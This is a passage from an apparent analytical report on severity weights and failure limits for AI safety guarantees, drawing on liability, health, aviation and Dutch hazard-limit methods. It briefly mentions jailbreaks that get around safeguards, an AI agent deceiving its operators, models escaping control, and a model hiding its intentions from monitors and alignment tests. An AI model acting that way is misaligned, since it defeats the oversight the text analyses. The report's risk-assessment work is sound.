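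AISI found no real-world harm from the 19 actions. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected that a file was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. All 19 actions would therefore score zero for actual harm, the same as a run in which nothing went wrong. AISI instead assessed each action by the harm it could have done, which is more useful for a guarantee because the next maintainer may be less careful.

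## Ways to set severity weights

A scale such as L0 to L6 ranks failures by severity, but a severity-weighted bound also depends on how many times worse one level is than another. Developers can base these ratios on monetary values, health statistics, expert judgement, or a model of how a failure leads to harm.

### Money: the copyright estimate

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* estimates how much copyright violations would cost a chatbot operator in a year. It assumes a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries. The failure rate comes from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and applies to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

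| Factor | Evidence | Estimate | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries a year | 1,000 users, ten queries a day | 3.65 million | 10^6.5 |
| Share that are copyright jailbreaks | 9,845 of 1,039,785 WildChat queries match known jailbreak patterns | 1% | 10⁻² |
| Failure rate on those queries | GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench | 0.6% | 10⁻² |
| Share of failures that end in a lawsuit | 3,944 US federal cases a year, about 2 million takedown notices | 0.2% | 10⁻³ |
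| Loss per lawsuit | 202 US statutory-damages awards, 2011–2020 | $31,591 | 10^4.5 |
| Liability a year | Product of the five factors | about $14,000 | $10⁴ |

The unrounded figures imply 219 failures a year and one lawsuit about every 27 months. The severity weight of a single failure is 0.2% of $31,591, or about $63.

Two of these factors are weak proxies. The 1% covers jailbreaks on every subject because nobody has a reliable figure for the share that concern copyright. The 0.2% is the ratio of lawsuits to takedown notices, most of which are unrelated to chatbots, and a copyright violation in a private conversation may never lead to a notice. The paper presents its result as an order-of-magnitude illustration and does not recommend it for deployment decisions.

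A more basic problem with the last factor is that $31,591 is a typical award, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the awards, whereas expected liability requires the ordinary average. The paper puts awards two standard deviations above the typical one at about $2.9 million. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, the ordinary average is about 13 times the typical award, or roughly $400,000. Using that average raises expected liability to about $180,000 a year and the weight of one failure to about $800. The paper uses the typical award to avoid a worst case driven by rare, very large awards, but an expected loss has to include those awards in proportion to their probability.

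Liability also measures the operator's loss, not the victim's. If a chatbot copies an author's book and the author doesn't sue, the author has still lost something, but nothing is added to the total. A developer who uses liability to measure severity will therefore give little weight to harms whose victims cannot afford a lawyer or never find out what happened.

### Health and life

Health economists count harm in *disability-adjusted life years*, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. A death counts as one DALY for each year the person could otherwise have expected to live. An illness counts as its duration in years times a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). The Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of these weights, gives severe depression a weight of about 0.66. If a chatbot's bad advice causes one user a year of severe depression,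 the harm is 0.66 DALYs. If it causes the death of a 30-year-old with 57 years left, the harm is 57 DALYs, about 86 times as much.

These weights depend on how researchers ask for them. In early versions of the study, researchers asked health professionals to trade off cures for different conditions, and blindness received a weight of about 0.6. In the 2010 version, they asked members of the public which of two described people was healthier, and the weight fell to about 0.2. DALYs also leave out harms other than ill health, such as theft or loss of privacy.

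The *value of a statistical life* converts a risk of death into money. Economists infer it from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, or the extra wages they demand for small increases. The US Department of Transportation put it at $13.7 million for 2024. At that value, 100,000 people would each pay $137 to reduce their chance of dying by one in 100,000, or $13.7 million in total to prevent one expected death.

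The figure describes small changes in risk spread over many people. It doesn't show what a person would accept in exchange for certain death, and multiplying it by a million is a poor guide to how bad the loss of a million people would be. It also weights deaths differently than DALYs do. A regulator using one value for everyone counts the death of an 80-year-old the same as that of a 30-year-old, while a DALY calculation might count the 80-year-old's death about a sixth as much. A developer comparing failures of a care-home assistant with those of a homework assistant could reverse their ranking by switching methods.

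### Expert judgement

When no price or health statistic fits, a developer can ask experts for the weights directly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* does this in a trial benchmark on chatbots and the mental health of American teenagers. It starts from a four-level clinical scale that runs from no need for action (0) to a need for immediate or intensive action (3). Experts converted levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 to weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

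Under the experts' weights, the top level is ten times as severe as level 1, but using the level numbers as weights would make it only three times as severe. This difference can change which of two chatbots does more harm. Suppose one fails in 30 conversations at level 1 and the other fails in ten at level 2. The first does more harm if the level numbers are the weights, by 30 to 20, but the second does more under the experts' weights, by 4 to 3.

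A clinical action level records how urgently someone should respond, which is not quite the same as how much harm a bad reply would do. A teenager in immediate danger may already have a doctor and a family watching closely, while a bad reply to someone with a milder problem may go unnoticed for months.

The benchmark multiplies each weight by how far the reply falls short of good practice, and then by the estimated number of conversations. For suicide attempts that result in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol has about 14 times the potential harm of Claude Sonnet 5, mostly because of their assumed platform shares of 59% and 3%. Dividing each total by its number of conversations reverses the order, with about 0.34 units of harm per conversation for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5. The total is useful to a public-health official deciding where to act first, but a bound on harm per request requires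 dividing by the number of conversations.

In a much larger exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks over three rounds. The experts saw each other's reasons between rounds. For each risk, they divided probability among five severity levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for 2025 to 2030. Averaging the level numbers, without a conversion like the clinical one, gives each risk a score.

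| Risk, with no new safeguards | Average score | Probability of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Dangerous capabilities and false information differ by 1.5% in their scores and by a factor of 1.7 in their probability of catastrophe, though the intervals overlap slightly. If catastrophic outcomes account for most of the expected harm, the factor of 1.7 is much closer to the true difference in expected harm. The scores also understate the value of safeguards. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective measures, they lowered the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, to 7%, but no risk's average score fell by more than 0.53 points.

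The levels span wide ranges. "Substantial" covers 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" goes up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" begins above that. The financial definitions do not match these numbers. The substantial range ends at 99 casualties or $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. The severe range ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. Catastrophic harm starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, but at the Department of Transportation's value per life, a million deaths would be worth $13.7 trillion. An expert who thinks about money could therefore give the same scenario a different level than one who thinks about deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be grouped with more than 100 million deaths.

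Other researchers already rely on these scores. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares them with the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge, to see whether the companies recognise the most severe ones. Even ranking risks by average score assumes equal steps between levels. A risk that always reaches level 4 averages 4, and one split evenly between levels 2 and 5 averages 3.5. If level 5 is a thousand times as bad as level 4, the second risk ranks lower but has about 500 times the expected harm.

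### Why rank numbers cannot be multiplied

Many organisations multiply a likelihood level by a severity level to get a risk score. Suppose hazard X has likelihood 2 and severity 5, and hazard Y has likelihood 4 and severity 3. Their scores are 10 and 12, so Y appears slightly worse.

Suppose that likelihood 2 means one chance in 10,000 a year and likelihood 4 means one in 100, and that severity 3 is a loss of $1 million and severity 4 a loss of $10 million. Y's expected loss is $10,000 a year. If severity 5 is twice as bad as severity 4, X's expected loss is $2,000 a year, and Y is five times worse. If severity 5 is a thousand times as bad, X's expected loss is $1 million a year, and X is a hundred times worse. X scores 10 and Y scores 12 in both cases because the level numbers don't show how far apart the levels are.

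Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing. In his example, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. The matrix splits both at 0.5, rating a hazard "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. But every "low" hazard has a higher expected loss than every "medium" one. For example, a "low" hazard with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 has an expected loss of 0.14, while a "medium" hazard with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.035. The example depends on severe hazards being rare and mild ones common, which is also the usual pattern for AI failures.

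Cox's critics mostly accept the mathematics and try to design better matrices. Levine (2012), in *Improving Risk Matrices*, recommends logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies likelihood or severity by a fixed factor. If every step on both axes is a factor of ten, adding the two levels orders hazards by expected loss, to within the width of the categories. X and Y would then both score 7 and both have an expected loss of $10,000. Duijm (2015), in *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices*, also discusses how to scale the categories and suggests plotting hazards on continuous axes in some cases.

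Better axes on a risk matrix cannot make assessors agree on where a hazard belongs. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, found that people rated the same hazards very differently, and that their ratings still differed widely after long reflection. A matrix is still a reasonable way to decide which hazards to examine first, but a developer who wants to promise a limit on expected harm should use the underlying probabilities and losses.

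### Tracing a path from hazard to harm

A failure such as helping a hacker does no damage by itself, so experts asked to weight it have to imagine all the steps that might follow. A scenario model lists those steps with an estimate for each. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as mapping the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how harmful each path is. It treats a model's score on a capability test as an input to these estimates, since the score doesn't show who would use the capability or against whom.

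*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows its method from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors start with an aspect of the AI system that could contribute to harm, such as a capability, an area of knowledge or access to a tool. They imagine it at its highest plausible level, holding everything else fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. They then trace each harm step by step to the people or institutions it would affect. Using reference examples, they place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

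This approach covers many kinds of harm, but each estimate is rough. If an assessor underestimates both likelihood and severity by a factor of ten, the expected harm comes out a hundred times too small. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this imprecision because they think a narrower, more exact analysis would miss important risks.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) works through nine scenarios in more detail. In one, criminals break into small businesses, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. Annual harm is the number of criminal groups, times the number of attacks each group attempts in a year, times the probability that an attack succeeds, times the damage per successful attack.

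To estimate the number of groups before AI makes a difference, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates of ransomware gangs and assume that about 200 of these are ten-person groups. They estimate that 40% of the 200 target businesses of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. This leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

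They compare three estimates of how many attacks a group attempts each year. A ten-person group has time for about 150. An estimate based on past successes is about 350. A group that needs one ransom a month to keep its members motivated would have to attempt about 400. They settle on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. At a success rate of about 10%, ten groups would carry out 200 successful attacks a year. If each did $500,000 of damage, a figure invented for this example, the scenario would cost $100 million a year.

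With the success rate held at 10%, the low ends of the two ranges give 7.5 successful attacks a year and the high ends give 2,000. Both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so Murray and colleagues draw a random value for each factor, multiply the values, and repeat this many times to get a distribution of total harm. But some of the inputs are related. For example, the estimate of 350 attempts comes from dividing past successes by the assumed 10% success rate. If the true rate were 5%, the same records would imply 700 attempts and the same number of successes. Treating the number of attempts and the success rate as independent would therefore exaggerate the uncertainty.

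Nine cybersecurity experts and a language model playing five different experts estimated how AI would change each factor. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounds such gaps, so three factors that are each 70% lower reduce the product by a factor of 37. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in harm were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

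For two of the other scenarios, which relied on the language model alone, the calculation showed current AI reducing harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges of its estimates, which cut off the high values that had raised the original average. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

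Their result is also harm per year from all attackers with full access to AI, whereas a severity weight is harm per failure. If AI assistance added $100 million a year to ransomware losses and criminals got that assistance from 10,000 harmful answers, the average weight would be $10,000 per answer. To convert annual harm into a weight, a developer would need to know the number of harmful answers and decide how much to subtract for criminals who could have got the same help elsewhere.

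### One large accident or many small ones

None of these methods settles whether 1,000 deaths in one event are as bad as 1,000 separate deaths. A common way to express the choice is to give an event with N deaths a weight of N^α. With α = 1, the two cases count the same. With α = 2, the single event has a weight of a million, which is 1,000 times the combined weight of the separate deaths. Even α = 1.1 roughly doubles the weight of the single event.

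The argument for α = 1 is that each victim loses the same thing whether or not others die on the same day. With α = 2, a government should prefer 999,999 separate deaths to one accident that kills 1,000, which very few people would accept. The argument for a higher α is that large accidents also overwhelm hospitals, destroy communities and can leave too few people to rebuild. These losses are real, but a developer can estimate them and add them to the total without treating the deaths themselves as worse.

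In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney showed that avoiding large accidents can conflict with sharing risk fairly. Suppose a developer must choose between the certain death of one known person in a group of 100 and an independent 1% chance of death for each member of the group. Both options have one expected death, and most people would consider the second fairer. But the second might kill several people, so with α = 2 its expected weight is 1.99, compared with 1 for the first, and a developer using that weighting would choose the known person's death.

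Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, objected to any formula based only on the number of deaths, because a small accident can matter a great deal if it reveals that nobody understands or controls a technology. One death caused by an AI agent that had deceived its operators might justify more concern than ten caused by a known software bug, because it would change people's estimate of what could happen next. That is a good reason to investigate the death involving deception more thoroughly, but the future harm belongs in the estimate of future failures. Adding it to the severity weight of that death as well would count it twice.

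A higher α also makes it harder to find a stable average. If the probability that an accident kills more than N people is N^(−2), the average number of deaths again stays at about 2. With α = 2, the average weight is

1 + 2·ln M,

where M is the largest number of deaths counted. This is about 29 for a cap of a million deaths and 47 for a cap of ten billion, and it has no limit. Someone who chooses α = 2 therefore has to defend a cap that would hardly matter with α = 1.

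### When people disagree about the weights

A developer can often compare two systems without settling these disputes. In the invented deployment, let t be the stakes of a catastrophic request, and keep the ordinary and serious stakes at 1 and 1,000. Expected harm per request is

A: 0.00099 + 0.01 + 10⁻⁸·t

B: 0.0099 + 0.01 + 10⁻¹¹·t.

The serious class adds 0.01 to both totals, so it cancels. The totals are equal when t is about 890,000. A does less harm when t is below that value, and B does less when t is above it.

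| Stakes of a catastrophic request | A's expected harm | B's expected harm | A's harm divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.6 |
| 10⁶ | 0.021 | 0.020 | 1.05 |
| 10⁷ | 0.11 | 0.020 | 5.5 |
| 10⁹ | 10.0 | 0.030 | 335 |
| 10¹² | 10,000 | 10.0 | 998 |

People who put t at a million, a billion and a trillion disagree enormously about the harm, but all of them should choose B. Judging whether t is above the break-even value is also easier than estimating t itself. If an ordinary failure costs a dollar, B is better whenever a failure on a catastrophic request costs more than $890,000, about a fifteenth of the value of one statistical life. This threshold depends on how common such requests are, and if they were ten times rarer than assumed, it would rise to about $9 million.

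We can handle the dispute about large accidents in the same way. Suppose one death counts as a million ordinary failures and a failure on a catastrophic request kills 1,000 people. Then t is 10⁹ with α = 1 and 10¹² with α = 2. Both are far above the break-even value, so the same model is better either way. But B's expected harm rises from 0.03 with α = 1 to 10 with α = 2, which changes what the developer can promise.

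To make a promise about expected harm, the developer can ask the parties to agree on a range of weights and report the worst result within it. Expected harm is a sum of weights times fixed failure rates, so it is highest when every weight is at the top of its range. If the parties agree that t lies between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰, A's worst result is about 100 and B's is 0.12. A developer who releases B can then promise everyone whose weight is in the range that expected harm will be at most 0.12. The parties should fix the range before they see the test results. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes a system can demand a higher maximum.

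If the range includes the break-even value, the parties may still be able to agree by comparing how much more harm each choice could do than the other. B does at most about 1.8 times as much harm as A, however low t is, while A can do almost 1,000 times as much harm as B when t is high. Someone who is unsure about t therefore has a good reason to choose B, unless they are confident that catastrophic requests have low stakes.

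The worst result also depends on which weight stays fixed. The range from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ describes the ratio of catastrophic to ordinary stakes. If the parties fix catastrophic stakes at 10⁹ and let ordinary stakes vary from 0.1 to 1,000, the ratio covers the same range, but the worst results become 11.0 for A and 9.9 for B. The gap between the models nearly disappears because the worst case for both now occurs when ordinary stakes are very high. The parties should therefore fix the weight they can measure best. For most services that will be the weight for ordinary mistakes, which a developer can estimate from refunds, complaints and the time people spend on corrections.

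## Separate failure limits for each severity class

A developer can also make a promise about severity without adding different harms together. The developer sorts harms into levels, from the mildest to the worst, and sets a separate limit for each:

P(L ≥ s_k) ≤ ε_k for every level k.

L is again the harm from one request, and s_k is the smallest harm that counts as level k. Each limit covers its own level and everything worse. The people who set the limits have to agree on which harms are worse and how often they would tolerate each, but not on how many ordinary mistakes would be as bad as one catastrophe.

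In the invented deployment, a developer might choose these limits:

| Harm of at least | Limit per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 0.0010 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ |

B meets all three limits. A meets the first two but exceeds the third by a factor of 500. The third limit allows two failures in every 10,000 catastrophic requests, so a developer could support a claim of meeting it with about 15,000 tests in that class without a failure.

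### From limits to expected harm

Anyone who does have weights in mind can turn the limits into a bound on expected harm. Let G_k be the probability of harm at level k or above, and let s_0 be zero. If every harm equals one of the s_k, the probability of level k alone is G_k − G_(k+1), and

E[L] = Σ s_k·(G_k − G_(k+1)) = Σ (s_k − s_(k−1))·G_k.

The second sum collects the terms that contain the same G_k. It counts a catastrophic failure in steps: 1 for reaching the lowest level, 999 more for reaching the second, and the rest of the billion for reaching the third. Replacing each G_k with its limit gives

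1·10⁻² + 999·(2 × 10⁻⁵) + (10⁹ − 1,000)·(2 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 0.05.

The separate limits are a stronger promise than the bound on expected harm that follows from them. If a developer promises only that expected harm is at most 0.05, catastrophic failures could be two and a half times as common as the third limit allows, and failures of all kinds five times as common as the first limit allows.

Readers who weight severity differently can redo the calculation. The same limits keep expected harm below about 0.03 if a catastrophic failure has a weight of a million instead of a billion, and below about 20 if it has a weight of a trillion. The developer doesn't have to choose among these weights before promising the limits.

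The formula needs more care when a level covers a range of harms. If "serious" covered harms from 1,000 to just under a billion, a serious failure could be almost as bad as a catastrophic one, and the same three limits would bound expected harm only at about 20,000. If each level spanned a factor of ten, the error would stay below a factor of ten. The top level also needs a ceiling, because without one the limits don't bound expected harm.

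Separate limits also prevent a developer from offsetting catastrophic failures by reducing small ones. Suppose a model never failed on ordinary or serious requests but failed on three catastrophic requests in 10,000. Its expected harm would be 0.03, about the same as B's, but it would exceed the third limit. A model exactly at all three limits would pass, even though its expected harm would be higher, at 0.05.

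The limits imply weights even if nobody states them. If each level may contribute the same total harm, its weight must be inversely proportional to its limit. The three limits then make a serious failure 500 times as bad as an ordinary one, and a catastrophic failure 500 million times as bad. People may also set limits by what engineers can achieve, and the ratios are then weaker evidence of their values. But anyone asked to accept a set of limits can first calculate these ratios and judge whether they are reasonable.

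### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has attached probabilities to failures in aircraft systems since 1982. Its current guidance for large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failure conditions into five classes. A failure condition is an effect of one or more failures on the aircraft or the people in it.

| Class | Typical effect on people | Highest probability per flight hour |
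|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The limit falls by a factor of 100 at each step from minor to catastrophic. If each class is allowed the same total harm, a catastrophic condition is a million times as bad as a minor one. But the catastrophic class includes both an accident that kills two people and one that kills 300. At the Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per death, the harm from a minor condition would be about $27 based on the smaller accident and $4,100 based on the larger.

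These limits apply to each failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of 10⁻⁹ by dividing a target of at most one accident per ten million hours, for all systems together, among an assumed 100 conditions that could cause a fatal accident. If a fleet flies 50 million hours in total, a condition at its limit has about a 5% chance of occurring. If all 100 conditions are at their limits, the expected number of accidents is five.

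By the zero-failure rule, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without the failure to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Manufacturers instead usually rely on designs in which a catastrophe requires several failures at once. If two independent components each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in ten billion.

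This calculation assumes that failures are independent, so the FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. As a rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Two copies of one language model that check each other's work would probably count as a single component by this standard, because they have the same weaknesses. The FAA describes its numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement, and meeting them may not be enough for approval.

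### Limits by number of deaths

Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites often set limits on the yearly probability of an accident with N or more deaths. Plotted against N, these limits form a line. *Safety Standards*, part of a TU Delft online textbook, defines the line by its slope and its height at one death.

A Dutch decree on plants that handle dangerous substances, the *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), gave three points on such a line. They were a yearly probability of at most 10⁻⁵ for ten or more deaths, 10⁻⁷ for 100 or more, and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 or more, which all fit the formula 10⁻³/N², where N is the number of deaths. An authority that licensed a plant had to report how the plant's risk compared with these points and what could reduce it, but the points were not hard limits. The decree did set a hard limit for individuals. At homes, schools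 and hospitals near a new plant, the yearly chance of an accident killing someone who stayed there all the time could not exceed one in a million.

Applied to deaths, the formula for expected harm gives about 0.0002 deaths a year, or an average of one every 5,000 years, for a plant exactly on the line. This counts only accidents that kill ten or more people. About nine-tenths of these deaths would come from accidents that kill fewer than 100.

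The line implies a weight of N² for an accident with N deaths, because the tolerated probability falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on industrial and flood safety, notes that cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences instead gave every death the same weight. A later decree in the Staatsblad (2013) used the same slope as the line for routes that carry dangerous substances but tolerated ten times the probability. Two limits can therefore imply the same relative weights and still allow very different amounts of harm.

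It also matters whether a limit applies per year or per request. At a billion requests a day, the invented developer's third limit, 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per request, allows about seven catastrophic failures a year. The Dutch value for a single plant is 10⁻⁹ a year for 1,000 deaths. If each of the service's failures killed 1,000 people, their rate would be about seven billion times the Dutch value, even though the developer's limit looks much stricter.

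### Risk thresholds for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed limits of this kind for the most capable AI systems. It defines a *risk threshold* as one or more pairs of likelihood and severity. It contrasts this with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability, such as being able to guide someone through making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards.

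They recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable. It should then trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm and find the abilities at which the risk would exceed that level. Those abilities become the capability thresholds. The company should rely mainly on these thresholds to make decisions because abilities are much easier to measure than risk.

Setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They consider current estimates too unreliable to decide anything alone, partly because there is little data from past incidents, so for now they want risk thresholds only to inform decisions. The FAA and the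 Dutch authorities used their numbers in much the same way, although aviation has far more operating experience to check its estimates against.

Other industries have no agreed limit that AI developers could copy. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths is 10⁻⁶ for the transport of dangerous substances in the UK and 10⁻¹¹ for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, a 100,000-fold difference. Each country treats the risk as unacceptable above 100 times its acceptable value. Many industries use two such limits and require operators whose risk lies between them to keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

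The right limit also depends on which dangers it covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI developer with separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control should likewise add them up before comparing the total with a limit for all catastrophes.

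For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit how much an AI system increases the risk. They would measure the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. But the size of the increase depends on the baseline the developer chooses. If every company assumes that its competitors will release equally dangerous models anyway, each can claim to add almost no risk while the total keeps rising.

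### Catastrophe as a single line

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines one level of severity, catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

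This definition gives an incident a severity weight of zero up to the line and the same positive weight above it. Suppose one model causes an incident with 51 deaths every ten years, and another causes an incident with 50 deaths every month. The second kills more than 100 times as many people a year, but only the first causes an incident that counts as a catastrophe under the definition. An incident with 51 deaths also counts as much as one with five million, so a developer who made the worst outcomes a thousand times less deadly might get no credit for it.

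The threshold is partly arbitrary. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of the bill set it at more than 100 people, so an incident with 75 victims and little property damage would have had no weight under that draft but has full weight now. The definition also treats 50 victims and $1 billion in property damage as equivalent, which implies $20 million per victim. That is more than the Department of Transportation's value for a death, even though many of the victims may be injured rather than killed.

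The law sets a lower threshold for reporting. A developer must report a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury, normally within 15 days. Deception that materially increases catastrophic risk can be reportable even if no one is injured. But a chemical attack that killed 40 people with a model's help would not clearly meet the reporting criteria unless the model's weights had been stolen or the model had escaped control.

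While it was still a bill, New York's RAISE Act had a narrower standard than California's. It required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Read literally, this could exclude the events that matter most to a severity-weighted guarantee. For example, few people would call deaths a probable consequence of a release with a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people, even though its expected toll is 1,000 deaths.

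OpenAI's first framework for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, set a much higher financial threshold than California's. It defined catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of many individuals. A cyberattack that did $50 billion of property damage and hurt nobody would have fallen below that threshold, despite doing 50 times the damage needed to meet California's. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), instead refers to "severe harm", and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, combines that term with California's phrase "foreseeable and material".

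None of these phrases is a numerical probability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the second version, promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risks. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the required level of assurance was still very unclear. The objection is fair, because two people could agree on that phrase while one meant a yearly risk of one in 100 and the other meant one in a million. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews of whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access.

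A numerical limit would make the standard clearer but could be very hard to meet. The Dutch line allows a yearly probability of at most about four in ten million for an accident with 51 or more deaths. For the invented deployment, with 365 billion requests a year, that is about one in 10¹⁸ per request, far beyond what testing could show. The developer would have to base its case on safeguards that fail independently, as aircraft manufacturers do. OpenAI uses four layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can help. If three independent layers each stopped 999 dangerous actions in 1,000, only one in a billion would get through. But a model that can hide its intentions from a monitor may also have hidden them during the alignment tests, and under the FAA's rule the monitor and the tests would then count as one layer.

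## Whether weighting by harm moves the specification problem

The aviation and Dutch limits count deaths, but an AI developer sees only requests and answers. To estimate harm from those, the developer has to describe what happens after an answer leaves the system. Critics can therefore object that every severity-weighted guarantee requires a description of the inputs, as a failure rate does, plus an account of the consequences that is at least as hard to write. On this view, weighting by harm only moves the specification problem from inputs to consequences.

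When someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is safe for a child, the harm from a wrong answer depends on who is asking, what they do with the answer, and what they would have done without the chatbot. A nurse will probably notice the error, a parent may give the dose, and a novelist may print it. Without the chatbot, the parent might have read the label, phoned a pharmacist or guessed. The developer's logs usually record none of this, but they do record the questions, so the developer can at least check a description of inputs against data.

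*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. A developer can check a rule about how outputs relate to inputs without a model of the world, but needs one to check a rule about outcomes.

### More quantities to estimate

For guarantees about total harm, weighting by harm makes the specification problem larger rather than just moving it. The frequency of rare requests barely affects an overall failure rate, but it can greatly affect expected harm. If catastrophic requests were ten times as common as assumed, model A's failure rate would rise by less than one in ten million, but its expected harm would rise from 10 to 100. A developer who weights by harm therefore has to estimate both how often the requests with the least data occur and how much harm failures on them would cause.

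Suppose that the developer's estimates for the catastrophic class could be wrong in either direction by a factor of 10 for its share of use, 100 for its stakes and 3 for the model's failure rate. On a logarithmic scale with base ten, these are errors of 1, 2 and 0.48. If they are independent and roughly normal on that scale, they combine as

√(1² + 2² + 0.48²) ≈ 2.29,

so the product is uncertain by a factor of about 190. The table shows how much this would shrink if the developer could learn one of the three exactly.

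| Quantity known exactly | Remaining uncertainty in expected harm |
|---|---|
| None | factor of 190 |
| Failure rate | factor of 170 |
| Share of use | factor of 110 |
| Stakes | factor of 13 |

Perfect testing of the model hardly helps. For model B, the catastrophic class contributes 0.01 to expected harm, but an error of up to a factor of 190 in either direction puts that contribution anywhere from about 0.00005 to 1.9. If this range covers 95% of the plausible values, their average is about 37 times the median, because the high values pull it up. If the errors are not independent and an optimistic developer underestimates all three quantities, the estimate could be 3,000 times too low.

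Comparing two models is much less uncertain. Shares and stakes are the same for A and B, so errors in them cancel, unless the severity of a failure depends on the output. In the catastrophic class, A does 1,000 times as much harm as B. If each failure rate is uncertain by a factor of 3, that ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 5, so A still does at least 200 times as much harm. The objection is therefore serious for a developer who promises a particular amount of harm, but much weaker for one who only has to choose the safer model.

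### Agreeing only on catastrophes

A developer may not need to describe every consequence. People who disagree about how bad an insult or a wasted afternoon is may still agree that an engineered plague must never happen. The specification problem would then move to deciding which outcomes count as the worst, which is easier than assigning a value to every outcome.

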